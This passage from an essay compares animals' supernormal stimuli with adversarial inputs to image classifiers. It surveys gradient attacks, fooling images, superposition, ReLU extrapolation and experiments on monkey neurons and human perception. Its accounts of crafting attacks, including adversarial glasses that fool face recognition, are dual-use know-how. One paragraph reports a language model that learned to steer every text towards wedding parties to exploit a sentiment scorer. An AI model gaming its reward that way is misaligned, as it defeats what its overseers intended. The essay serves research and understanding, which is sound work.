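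Ramachandran and Hirstein proposed ways to close this gap. One was to measure skin conductance, which rises with emotional arousal, while people look at a caricature and a photograph of the same person. Photographs distorted in other ways would show whether strangeness alone had the same effect. Arousal is a broad measure, though, and a frightening picture would also raise it. Ramachandran and Hirstein also predicted that a brain area for faces would respond more to an outline sketch than to a colour photograph. *Art and Neuroscience* criticises Ramachandran for not describing his brain-imaging tests or saying what they should find, which is a little unfair given that prediction.

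Their other suggestion was to show a caricature to a monkey cell that responds to one particular face. Ramachandran later wrote that experiments by Doris Tsao had confirmed the stronger response they expected. If the axis formula is right, the prediction was only partly confirmed, because a caricature makes some cells fire more and others less. A cell's firing rate also doesn't show whether the monkey enjoys the picture.

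### Artists as optimisers

In *Sensory Optimization*, Owain Evans (2019) proposes a different basis for exaggeration in art, modelled on *feature visualisation*, the kind of search that produced the optimised superstimulus for the brain's face area. A program starts from random noise or a photograph, calculates how changing each pixel would alter the response of some part of a trained neural network, adjusts all the pixels slightly to increase that response, and repeats. Evans suggests that artists do something comparable by trial and error, adjusting their work to increase the response of the human visual system.

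Evans bases the argument on neural networks that were trained to label photographs and had almost no exposure to art. Feature visualisation on these networks produces images that look like simplified, intensified animals, and some that resemble abstract patterns. A related technique, style transfer, redraws a photograph with the textures of a painting or a charcoal sketch. Evans argues that if networks can do this without learning about art, people need no inborn art instinct or learned visual language to make and understand basic pictures. A child whose parents kept him from nearly all pictures until he was 19 months old recognised line drawings immediately.

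This account needs no S−, so it avoids the problem of the changing comparison. It also relates to caricature. When the target is the probability that an image shows a fox, the program can raise it by making the image less like a dog as well as more like a fox, just as C's share rose when the picture moved away from B.

Evans concedes that people can't optimise as a network does, since a painter adds one stroke at a time and may be unable to tell how strongly a brain cell is firing. But people can judge how typical something is, and how well a feature such as stripes identifies a tiger. They can also learn from one another, so a long line of painters, each changing the standard Madonna a little, could optimise it together.

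The networks are an inconsistent guide to human vision. An object detector that did fairly well on European paintings also labelled people in one picture as a "stop sign" and a "frisbee". People compose photographs for human viewers, so a network trained on photographs has had some indirect exposure to art. Evans suggests training on raw binocular video instead.

Liking is also difficult to explain here. Evans mentions an argument that beauty is associated with what is typical and the vividness of caricature with what is distinctive. If so, a search for one would often lead away from the other. The networks had also learned the names of objects but no emotions, so they could be optimised towards "dog" but not towards "sadness". Evans proposes training networks on photographs labelled with the feelings they evoke, then testing whether the resulting images move people. Evans expects less success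 with art that conveys ideas or the experience of a particular war, because a network can put into a picture only what it has learned.

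## Adversarial inputs and what classifiers do outside their training range

Feature visualisation with a different target can also make a classifier give a wrong answer. An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has made or chosen to cause a wrong answer.

Many adversarial inputs are normal images with a tiny change. Write x for the image, δ for the change and f for the classifier. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, define x + δ as adversarial if

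f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is a limit low enough that a person would still classify the image correctly.

Other adversarial inputs are images that people cannot recognise. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced images of this kind that networks labelled with 99.99% confidence. One network classified an image resembling television static as a lion with complete confidence. These "fooling images" are easy to make. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits. It assigned more than 50% confidence to some digit for 98% of them, and its average confidence in these mistakes was 93%.

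An optimised superstimulus is an image that drives one unit of a network or one neuron harder than natural images do. It is adversarial in the strict sense only if the unit stands for a class that the image doesn't belong to. Many units inside a network don't stand for any class, so their response to the image can't be a misclassification.

### Many small changes that add up

Early explanations blamed the extreme irregularity of deep networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. The simplest classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, like the overlap score for peak shift. To raise the total as much as possible, an attacker increases every input with a positive weight and decreases every input with a negative one. If each of n inputs moves by ε, and the weights have an average size of m, the total rises by

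ε × m × n

Suppose a classifier has 1,000 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average weight of 1. If each input moves by 0.01, the total rises by 0.01 × 1 × 1,000 = 10. If the classifier turns its total into a probability with the usual S-shaped curve, a rise from −3 to 7 increases the probability from 5% to 99.9%. The same change to only 10 inputs would raise the total by 0.1.

The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. If each of the 1,000 inputs moved up or down by 0.01 at random, most of the changes would cancel, and the total would typically move by about 0.3. So a classifier can handle random noise well and still fail when an attacker makes changes of the same size. The argument holds only if the weights stay about as large when inputs are added, because the total would not grow if they shrank in proportion.

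Goodfellow and colleagues applied this idea to deep networks by calculating whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase the error, then changing every pixel by the same amount in that direction. On handwritten digits, with a change of a quarter of the brightness range, a single-layer classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong, and a deep network got 89.4% wrong with an average confidence of 97.6%. People can see a change of that size but can still read the digits. On a photograph, they changed a network's answer with a step of 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store.

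The single-layer result shows that a classifier can be vulnerable without being deep or complex. Networks built from bell curves, whose units respond only near a particular point, had the advantage of low confidence when they were wrong. They misclassified 55.4% of the altered digits, but their average confidence in those answers was 1.2%, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on normal digits. These networks generalize poorly, though, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper versions well.

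A partial remedy is *adversarial training*, which adds altered images with their correct labels to the training set. It reduced the deep network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the retrained network made a mistake, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a network does not behave linearly between an image and its altered version, and that it is less linear in the attacker's direction than in a random one. This refutes the strict form of the linear account. But a class score can rise steadily even if its graph has many small bends, and Goodfellow and colleagues had found that class scores changed in long, nearly straight stretches as they enlarged the alteration. The idea that small changes add up may therefore survive without the claim that networks are linear between the two images.

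### Growing confidence and drifting answers

A linear score has no upper limit, so it can become extreme for inputs far from the training data. Many image classifiers use *ReLU* units, which output zero when their total input is negative and the total itself otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions and is exactly linear within each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that when almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, the network's confidence in one class approaches 100%. This happens because the input eventually enters an outermost region and stays there. Each class score then changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the highest score and the rest keeps growing.

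For example, let t be the distance travelled, and suppose the scores for two classes are 2t + 1 and t + 3, so the gap between them is t − 2. The network's confidence in the leading class is 73% at t = 3, 95% at t = 5 and 99.995% at t = 12, though its training data gives no information about inputs that far out.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because no pixel can be brighter than white. But they still found noise images within the normal brightness range that networks classified with high confidence. Training a network to be unsure about noise only partly fixed this, because the network could still be confident about images very close to the noise. They got much better results by searching near each noise image for the one the network was most confident about, then training the network to be unsure about that image.

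*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a nearly opposite tendency. The researchers trained networks on eight image or text datasets and tested them on increasingly unusual inputs, such as blurred photographs, sketches of familiar objects, and reviews by new groups of customers. As the inputs became more unusual, the outputs drifted towards a constant answer, usually close to the best guess a network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on ten equally common classes, that guess is a 10% probability for each class.

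They traced this to the size of the signals inside the network. Training adjusts the weights to respond to the patterns in the training images. A strange image contains fewer of those patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the output depends mostly on the constants that each layer adds.

The drift can be useful if the average answer is cautious. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for naming each of ten classes, with 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. A blind guess earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 on average, so a network that predicts the average reward for each option declines. Their network declined more often as the images got noisier.

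Adversarial images were an exception. Altered digits produced larger signals inside the network than normal digits, and moved its answers further from the average. Speckled noise had a similar effect on a network that estimated people's ages from photographs. The network judged speckled faces to be older, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

### Where the question stands in 2026

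The two findings are compatible because the inputs leave the training range in different ways. Hein and colleagues multiply the input without limit, which strengthens whatever features the network responds to. Blurring a photograph weakens those features. The theoretical part of Kang and colleagues' paper also assumes inputs of limited size.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, also conclude that each result is right in its own setting. They expect outputs to diverge in networks that take few inputs, predict an unlimited quantity and lack *normalisation*, a step that rescales the signals inside a network, and to drift to the average in networks with many inputs, normalised signals or outputs that are probabilities. Parts of this are doubtful. Restricting outputs to probabilities doesn't answer Hein and colleagues, because it still allows a confidence of 100%.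 Kang and colleagues found much the same shrinking signals with and without normalisation, so it can't be the whole cause of the drift.

Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps its average output within fixed limits, however far the input lies from the training data. Their experiments with networks of finite width agreed. Networks without the step continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off. The guarantee also depends on how the network is trained, because some networks with normalisation can fit the training data perfectly with weights that still produce unlimited outputs elsewhere.

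How a network extrapolates also depends on its type of unit. *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that networks of S-shaped units settle to constant values far from the data. Rocha and colleagues trained three small networks on the curve x² for x from −3 to 3. Beyond that range, the ReLU network continued in a straight line, and the one with S-shaped units flattened out near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third used GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in current language models. It came closest to the curve just outside the training range, but at x = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

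Better training on the same data can't remove this dependence on the network's design. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) shows that, for any limited range of data, infinitely many rules agree within it and disagree arbitrarily outside. In its example, a ninth-degree polynomial differs from the sine wave by at most 0.007 between −π and π, so both fit training data from that range almost equally well. At 2π, the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 11.9. Enquist and Arak's argument for hidden preferences relies on the same fact.

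As of 2026 there is no general answer to what classifiers do outside their training range. Their behaviour depends on the units, on normalisation, and on how the input departs from the data. Their outputs often drift towards an average, but this gives little protection against an attacker, who can look for the exceptions.

### Fragile features and crowded units

The linear account explains how small changes add up, but explains little about what they change. In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that predict the right class in ordinary images but that a tiny alteration can reverse, and people don't notice these patterns. On this view, an altered picture of a dog contains some of the evidence for "cat" that the network learned.

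The best evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" came from a test with deliberately wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues altered images until a network gave a wrong answer, labelled them with that answer, and trained a new network on them. The new network classified many normal images correctly. If the alterations had been meaningless noise, it should have learned nothing useful from them.

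Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, put more weight on how a network stores what it has learned. In *superposition*, a network represents more features than it has units by giving each feature a direction that partly overlaps with others. The reading for feature j is then

reading of j = aⱼ + the sum over other features i of aᵢ × (overlap of i and j)

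where each a is how strongly a feature is present. Suppose that 50 other features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, and that the network ignores any reading below 0.5. A normal image has only a few features, so two of the others at full strength add 0.2 and the network ignores it. An attacker who adds all 50 at a strength of 0.2 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1.0, and the network detects a cat.

Gorton and Lewis tested whether crowding makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial inputs, using small networks that had to represent 100 features with only 20 units. They controlled the crowding by changing how often each feature occurred, because rare features can share units with less interference. More crowded networks were generally more vulnerable, although vulnerability dropped when features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training made the networks less crowded.

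The evidence from a full-sized image classifier is less direct, because nobody can yet control how much superposition it has. Gorton and Lewis used a second network to break the classifier's internal signals into separate features. This worked better on classifiers with adversarial training, which suggests they have less superposition. Altered images also activated about 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as normal images, as the account predicts. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause and might be the main one, which is more cautious than their title.

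Stevinson and colleagues concluded that superposition is sufficient but not necessary to make a network vulnerable to attack. In small networks, they could calculate the best attack from the overlaps between features, and a search program found attacks that pointed in nearly the same direction. As the networks' feature arrangements became more alike, the share of attacks on one network that also worked on another rose from 5% to 98%. This may explain why an image altered to mislead one network often misleads others. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed this to networks learning similar weights.

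The accounts can be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) argues that adversarial training removes a network's fragile features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces crowding. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey from the following month, cautions that a formula for attacking overlapping features doesn't show that overlap causes the vulnerability. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes superposition itself as still a hypothesis in large language models.

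### Altered images and monkey neurons

In *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) tried to mislead primate brains by altering human faces to pass for monkey faces, and monkey faces to pass for human ones. They recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys and asked people to sort the same kinds of images. They measured each alteration as the average squared change in pixel value. The largest alteration they tested was 800, while a human face and a monkey face typically differed by about 6,500.

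At that size, the best method made the neurons' activity look like a response to a monkey face for 21% of the human faces. The best method in the other direction succeeded for 69% of the monkey faces. These alterations were far larger than those needed to mislead networks. Images computed to mislead networks had essentially no effect on the neurons or on people, even when the alterations were easy to see.

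The successes are also hard to interpret. The best method for human faces used a network that translates between human and monkey faces, and its alterations worked almost as well on the neurons when the researchers applied them upside down (16%). They suspect that the upside-down alterations still contained monkey features. If so, a neuron's response to a human face with monkey features added may not be an error.

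Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust*, altered images to change the firing of particular neurons. They recorded from 21 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing in monkeys. Each day for six days, they used a network model of these sites to compute the alterations that should change firing most, showed the altered images to a monkey, and corrected the model with the results. Between the second day and the last, the smallest alterations became 2.7 times as effective.

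The recording sites were about ten times less sensitive to these alterations than the units of a standard network, but slightly more sensitive than the units of networks with adversarial training. The true difference from the adversarially trained networks may be larger, because Guo and colleagues could calculate the worst alterations for a network exactly but had only an imperfect model of the neurons. These results compare single sites with single units. A monkey presumably recognises things from many neurons at once, so an alteration that changes one neuron's response may not mislead the animal.

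The alterations could also turn a weak stimulus into a superstimulus. Guo and colleagues took pictures from the categories that a site responded to least, which for one site included dogs, and altered them to raise its firing. The total change was equivalent to turning about 33 pixels from black to white, spread over the whole picture. On average the sites then fired 310 times a second, compared with 216 for the average picture in their favourite categories, though an unusually effective natural picture might have come closer to 310. The altered pictures did not usually look like anything from the favourite categories.

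*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* optimised a face image against a fixed brain model, with no new recordings to correct the model. Over 3,000 steps, the program adjusted a grey image to raise the predicted activity of the face area and lower the average elsewhere in the cortex. The results below are on the model's scale, where zero is roughly the normal level.

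| Image | Predicted activity of the face area |
|---|---|
| Random noise | −0.020 |
| Line drawing of a face | 0.039 |
| Photograph of a face | 0.080 |
| Optimised image | 0.339 |

The optimised image contained parts of a face, such as eyes and the ridge of a nose. A colour version scored about the same (0.343), but the program had covered it with a fine pink and green texture. The paper treats this texture as adversarial because it raises the prediction without making the image more like a face. Across five runs, the highest-scoring image was not clearly the most face-like.

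The predicted response, four times that to a photograph, is much larger than the 1.4-fold advantage that Guo and colleagues measured in monkeys. Yuan and colleagues found that models fitted to neurons' responses to normal images could not predict the responses to altered ones. An image computed to push such a model to its extreme is a hard test of its predictions, so the fourfold figure may reflect the model more than the brain.

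## Do supernormal stimuli parallel adversarial inputs?

Several researchers have likened the objects that exploit an animal's recognition rule to the images that exploit a machine's. Evans compares images optimised for a network with the superstimuli used in animal research, because both are simplified, lie outside the normal range and cause intense activation. Laan and de Polavieja (2018), in *Sensory cheating*, suggest that the bright colours of some guppies may partly work as "adversarial examples or hyper-stimuli". Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, compare adversarial images with visual illusions, because both involve inputs shifted away from natural ones.

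A full argument for the parallel needs five premises:

1. An animal's recognition rule and a machine classifier both turn inputs into scores, and a limited set of cases fixed each rule.
2. Outside those cases, the score follows from the form of the rule.
3. Some input outside those cases scores higher than every normal one.
4. A strong response to that input is an error.
5. Something searches for such inputs.

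Supernormal stimuli and adversarial inputs look like the same kind of thing if all five premises are true of both. Each premise is true of some examples of each, but few examples satisfy all five.

### Limited cases and the form of the rule

A limited range of cases shapes both animals' recognition rules and classifiers' rules. Gulls, for example, do not encounter giant green eggs in nature. But a classifier's rule is more fixed than an animal's. A classifier usually stops learning when its training ends, so the same altered image misleads it every time. By contrast, gull chicks change their preferences within days, and some of Livesey and McLaren's participants changed their rule during the test.

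Networks also learn from a narrower range of cases than people do. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, point out that training images lack the richness of everyday experience, and that a classifier learns one task while human vision serves many. They cite experiments in which networks were harder to mislead after training on more data or on several tasks at once. A gull deciding whether to roll an egg into its nest uses a rule for one task, so in this respect it may resemble a classifier more than a person naming objects does.

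The training cases influence a rule's score outside their range, though they can't determine it. Deep Dream, a program that Evans describes, alters a photograph to excite a whole layer of a network at once. With a network trained on ImageNet, which includes 120 breeds of dog, it turned a picture of meatballs into dog heads. With a network trained on photographs of places, it produces arches and windows.

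Laan and de Polavieja's simulation also shows the influence of training. They placed a model bird, 20 to 40 pixels tall, in 40,000 small natural scenes and trained a network to estimate its size. They then calculated how changing each pixel of the bird would alter the estimate on average, changed the bird accordingly, and repeated the process. The birds developed strong edges, dim centres and colours that never appeared in training, and the network's estimate of their size rose considerably. The same birds misled four other networks trained from different random starting weights, so the weakness was not specific to one network. They did not mislead a network with hardly any training, but this is to be expected, since a network that can't yet judge size is unlikely to misjudge it consistently.

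The score a recognition rule gives to a stimulus outside its training range depends on both the form of the rule and the training cases. Researchers haven't settled how the two combine, even for machines. Gorton and Lewis note that they still disagree about the basic mechanism behind adversarial inputs, so it's too early to say that supernormal stimuli share it.

### Scoring higher and changing class

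A supernormal stimulus has to elicit a particular response more strongly than a natural object does, whereas an altered image only has to score higher for a wrong class than for the right one. In Goodfellow and colleagues' best-known example, a network labelled a faintly altered photograph of a panda as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. The invented scores below show how such an image can change class without scoring especially high as a gibbon.

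| Image | Panda score | Gibbon score |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a panda | 9 | 3 |
| The same photograph, altered | 5 | 7 |
| Typical photograph of a gibbon | 2 | 10 |
| Image optimised for "gibbon" | 1 | 18 |

A giant green egg resembles the optimised image, because gulls rank it above real eggs while still treating it as an egg. The beetles' beer bottle is more like the altered panda, because males treat it as a female but nobody has shown that they rank it above real females. The bottle, the most famous supernormal stimulus, may therefore match an ordinary adversarial input better than the giant egg does.

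Optimised superstimuli, and probably the best egg dummies, score higher than every normal input. Altered photographs can be adversarial without doing so. A high score also doesn't establish which class an input belongs to. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* warns that the image it optimised for the brain's face area need not be a face to the model in any everyday sense.

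### What makes a response an error

A classifier's label usually counts as an error if people would reject it. This is a good standard when the designer wanted the machine to sort pictures as people do, but it is harder to apply to the work of Tom White, an artist whom Evans discusses. White used a search program to design abstract prints that networks label as everyday objects, and many of the prints also look like those objects to people. If a network labels such a print a toilet, whether the label is wrong depends on whether the designer wanted the network to recognise toilets or pictures of them.

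Animals have no designer, so their errors are usually defined by fitness. A response is an error if animals that make it leave fewer offspring than those that don't. A male beetle that spends hours on a bottle makes such an error. A gull that sits on a giant egg loses little if it soon goes back to its own eggs. A bee that prefers a colour slightly beyond the rewarded one may even gain, if this helps it avoid flowers without nectar.

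Caricature is the hard case for the premise that supernormal stimuli lead to wrong answers, because the Stanford students answered faster when shown exaggerated drawings and were still right. Someone could keep the premise by excluding caricatures, since the evidence that people recognize them better than real faces is weak. But the exclusion would depend on that evidence, because a caricature that people did recognize better than the real face would be supernormal and still lead to the right answer.

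Wiyatno and colleagues include both error and intention in their definition of an adversarial example, while the definition of a supernormal stimulus includes neither. The premise is therefore true of adversarial inputs by definition but only sometimes true of supernormal stimuli.

### Artefacts that carry information

The philosopher Cameron Buckner also doubts that the machine's answer is always a plain error. His *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) starts from the finding that networks rely on features that are fragile but useful. When Ilyas and colleagues removed such features from the training images, new networks were harder to mislead but less accurate on normal images. Buckner reports Eric Wallace's objection to their experiment with deliberately wrong labels. Wallace argued that because the first network's answers supplied the labels, the second network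 may simply have absorbed what the first had learned. Ilyas and colleagues conceded this but replied that only fragile features could have passed between the networks this way.

Researchers had tended to treat these features either as noise or as real patterns that people can't see. Buckner adds a third possibility, that some are *artefacts*, systematic patterns produced by the interaction between a processing method and the world. For example, a lens flare in a photograph carries useful information about the position and brightness of the light source, though nothing in the scene looks like the flare. Buckner also used to cycle through a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight reliably set off a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across a person's vision. The aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but it wasn't a feature of the forest.

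The Gibbs phenomenon is a closer comparison for peak shift. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves narrows the overshoot without removing it. The overshoot shows accurately where the jump is but gives the wrong height. It could help someone timing heartbeats but mislead someone who needs the voltage to set a pacemaker. Buckner concludes that whether a pattern counts as an unwanted artefact depends on what we want to use it for.

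Buckner does not discuss supernormal stimuli, but the idea carries over. The displaced peak in Hanson's pigeons shows on which side the unrewarded colour lay, but it does not match the colour that brought food. The gull chicks' preference for stripes may be similar. If it evolved for finding worms, stripes are a useful clue to food, and a chick that pecks at the rod is applying that clue in the wrong place. We can't say whether the response is an error, or how bad an error, until we know what it is for.

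Buckner suggests checking for artefacts by applying many different learning methods to the same data, because a feature that all of them pick up is less likely to come from one method's quirks. Ross-Smith proposes a similar comparison across many gull species, but she would take agreement among them as a sign of an accident of wiring. Both can be right, because related gulls share much of their wiring and don't count as independent methods. It would be better to test the chicks of unrelated birds that feed their young worms. If those chicks also favoured striped rods, this would support the idea that stripes carry information about food.

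Buckner's claim that there is usually no fact about what an adversarial image "really" depicts seems too strong for faintly altered photographs. For example, a panda photo with faint alterations still began with a real panda in front of the camera. The claim is more convincing for images that a program builds from noise.

### Who or what is searching

Supernormal stimuli and adversarial inputs can come from very different sources:

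| Source | Is it trying to raise the response? | What feedback does it get? |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter with egg dummies | Yes | The gull's choice between two dummies |
| Evolving signaller | No, but selection favours what works | The number of offspring |
| Maker of beer bottles | No | None from beetles |
| Gradient attack | Yes, on behalf of whoever runs it | The effect of every pixel at once |

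A gradient attack gets far more feedback than an experimenter with dummies can. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values, and the attack gets feedback on all of them in one step. An experimenter who changed one value at a time would need 150,528 dummies, and the gull would stop responding long before the end. Laan and de Polavieja gave their simulated birds the attacker's advantage, whereas real plumage changes through undirected mutations. They also kept the network fixed while the birds changed, which they acknowledge may not suit sexual selection.

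If the bottle that attracted Australian beetles is a supernormal stimulus, then such stimuli can arise without a search, since its maker wasn't trying to attract beetles. There may still have been a looser kind of search, because people drop many sorts of litter in the Australian bush and naturalists wrote about the sort that attracted beetles. Machines can also fail without a search. Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network confidently labelled random noise as digits.

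Makers of other products do get feedback from sales, and a company that keeps whichever recipe sells best searches much as an experimenter does. *The ARCH model*, a theoretical paper on behaviour, extends the term "supernormal stimuli" to fast food, pornography and digital media. But the term still requires comparing a product with a natural object, and the paper proposes how such products might work without testing them in that way.

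Training can also search for adversarial inputs without anyone intending it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes an accident at OpenAI, where Paul Christiano's team trained a language model to write text that a second model scored for positive sentiment. The second model gave very high scores to descriptions of wedding parties, and the language model learned to steer every text towards one, whatever the prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general problem as optimisation that reaches regions where the training data barely constrain the learned score. It recommends collecting human judgements on text that the optimised model is likely to produce.

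Evolution has a rough equivalent of this remedy. Female splitfins, for example, evolved resistance to the males' yellow bands. Such changes happen over generations, whereas a classifier's rule changes only when somebody retrains it.

### Tiny changes and visible ones

The strongest objection to the parallel is that a giant egg is obviously giant, while the alterations that mislead networks can be too faint for people to notice. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues that no known visual illusion is an adversarial example, because adversarial alterations exist for arbitrary images, whereas an illusion depends on a particular figure, such as a cube drawn from a particular angle. Supernormal stimuli are somewhat more general than illusions, since an experimenter can enlarge any egg and Brennan's program can caricature any face, but nobody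 can make a gull treat an arbitrary object as an egg by changing it slightly.

This objection distinguishes supernormal stimuli only from adversarial inputs made by tiny alterations. Other adversarial inputs include unrecognisable images and normal objects with conspicuous additions. Buckner describes a man who wore glasses with a computed pattern on the frames, and a face-recognition network identified him as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. Anyone can see that the glasses are odd, just as anyone can see that a striped rod is not a gull.

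The case against a parallel would be weaker still if unrecognisable images or tiny alterations also affected people. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that had misled networks, many of them apparently meaningless, and asked them to guess the machine's label. About 90% of participants did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, showed that this figure meant little. In the experiments with 48 possible labels, participants counted as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on just 2 of 48 images, and 45% of blindfolded participants would have met that standard. The average participant matched the machine on about 10% of images, compared with 2% from guessing.

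Dujmović and colleagues then chose the alternative labels more carefully. For example, one image showed a fluorescent orange curve that the network classified as a volcano, and the other options were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. With options chosen this way, people agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the options were random. People were apparently ruling out labels by colour and shape, whereas the network assigned over 99% confidence to one label out of a thousand.

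Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, scanned 14 people viewing altered photographs and found small differences between the brain's responses to computed alterations and to random noise. The alterations did not make people worse at the task, but the task was only to say whether two successive pictures both showed living things or both showed objects. The computed alterations pushed every picture towards "gibbon", so a face that looked slightly more like a gibbon would still have been a living thing.

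Veerabadran and colleagues used a more sensitive test. They altered one photograph, of an omelette for example, in two ways, such as towards "cat" and towards "truck", and showed people both versions side by side for as long as they liked. In some blocks of trials people picked the more cat-like picture, and in others the more truck-like one. With changes of at most 2 brightness levels on a scale from 0 to 255, people picked the picture altered towards the category they were asked about on 52% of trials, against 50% for guessing. Because their choices depended on the question, they can't simply have picked the sharper or more distorted picture.

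This effect is real but very small. In a choice between two pictures, d′ is √2 × Z(share of choices that follow the alteration), which gives about 0.07 for people. The choices of a network not used to compute the alterations followed them on 85.3% of trials, for a d′ of about 1.5, roughly twenty times as high. The alterations also rarely stopped people from naming the original object correctly. Google DeepMind (2024) stresses in its summary of the study that people still see the original class clearly when machines no longer identify it.

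Larger alterations can change what people report. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) computed alterations with adversarially trained networks. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. At the largest alteration size in the main tests, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original animal. When the alteration was designed to suggest a particular animal, people chose that animal 60% of the time, while guessing would give about 11%. Alterations of the same size from ordinary networks had no such targeted effect, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target animal. The method worked from many starting pictures, including random noise, so it partly meets the demand for generality.

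These alterations were small compared with the difference between two photographs, but they were probably visible. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the limit allows a typical change of about 0.08 per value, or 20 brightness levels out of 255. If a picture of a frog has visible dog features, "dog" is not clearly a wrong answer. The same doubt applies to the results of Yuan and colleagues, because their alterations of faces, which shifted the judgements of both monkeys and people, were even more obvious.

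People and networks therefore seem to differ partly in degree. Gaziv and colleagues found that people needed about twice as large a change as a comparable adversarially trained network. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* reports that networks trained to match human brain activity resist attack better, and that matching higher visual areas helps more. But similar sensitivity doesn't make the systems alike. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* cites evidence that robust networks still make different mistakes from people.

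Animals may also have undiscovered weaknesses to tiny alterations. Ethologists varied features they could see and name, such as size and speckling. They could not adjust thousands of points on an egg at once, so their dummies were bound to be visibly exaggerated.

### What the parallel predicts

If peak shift contributes to adversarial inputs, changing the class that a network must reject should change the image that scores highest. Researchers could train two networks on the same photographs of foxes, teaching one to tell foxes from dogs and the other to tell foxes from cats, and then optimise an image to maximise each network's "fox" score. The first image should exaggerate whatever separates foxes from dogs, and the second whatever separates foxes from cats. Theories of peak shift disagree on whether the shift is larger when the two classes are more alike, and replacing the dogs with coyotes,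 which look more like foxes, would test this.

Parts of this test have already been done. Ghirlanda and Enquist's small networks showed peak shift after training with an S+ and an S−. Laan and de Polavieja optimised images against a larger network, but that network estimated size and had no rival class to reject. Applying their method to the two fox networks would test the prediction directly.

Alterations that mislead one network often mislead others with similar training. Supernormal stimuli should likewise carry over between species with similar histories and fail between species with different ones. The cuckoo calls in *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* fit this prediction, since they did not make barn swallows bring more food. But the researchers played the calls only to swallows, and testing the prediction would require playing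 them to the cuckoo's regular hosts and to other unusual hosts.

Guppies with few predators evolve brighter colours, and Laan and de Polavieja suggest that these colours attract females because they lie outside the range that the fish's visual system handles accurately. If so, females from populations with dull males should also prefer bright males, and patterns computed from a good model of guppy vision should attract them more than randomly chosen bright colours.

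The most informative experiment would search for tiny alterations to pictures that change behaviour. Guo and colleagues improved their alterations for monkey neurons day by day, and they propose doing the same with what primates report seeing. Gaziv and colleagues' networks computed every alteration without learning from people's answers. Jansson and Enquist's chickens, which pecked at signals on a touch screen, would also be suitable subjects. A program could alter thousands of points in a picture, keep the changes that drew more pecks, and repeat this for many rounds with a strict limit on the size of the change. The strongest objection to the parallel would fail for chickens if pecking rose sharply while the picture looked the same to us, but it would stand if pecking rose only once the picture looked longer, brighter or larger.
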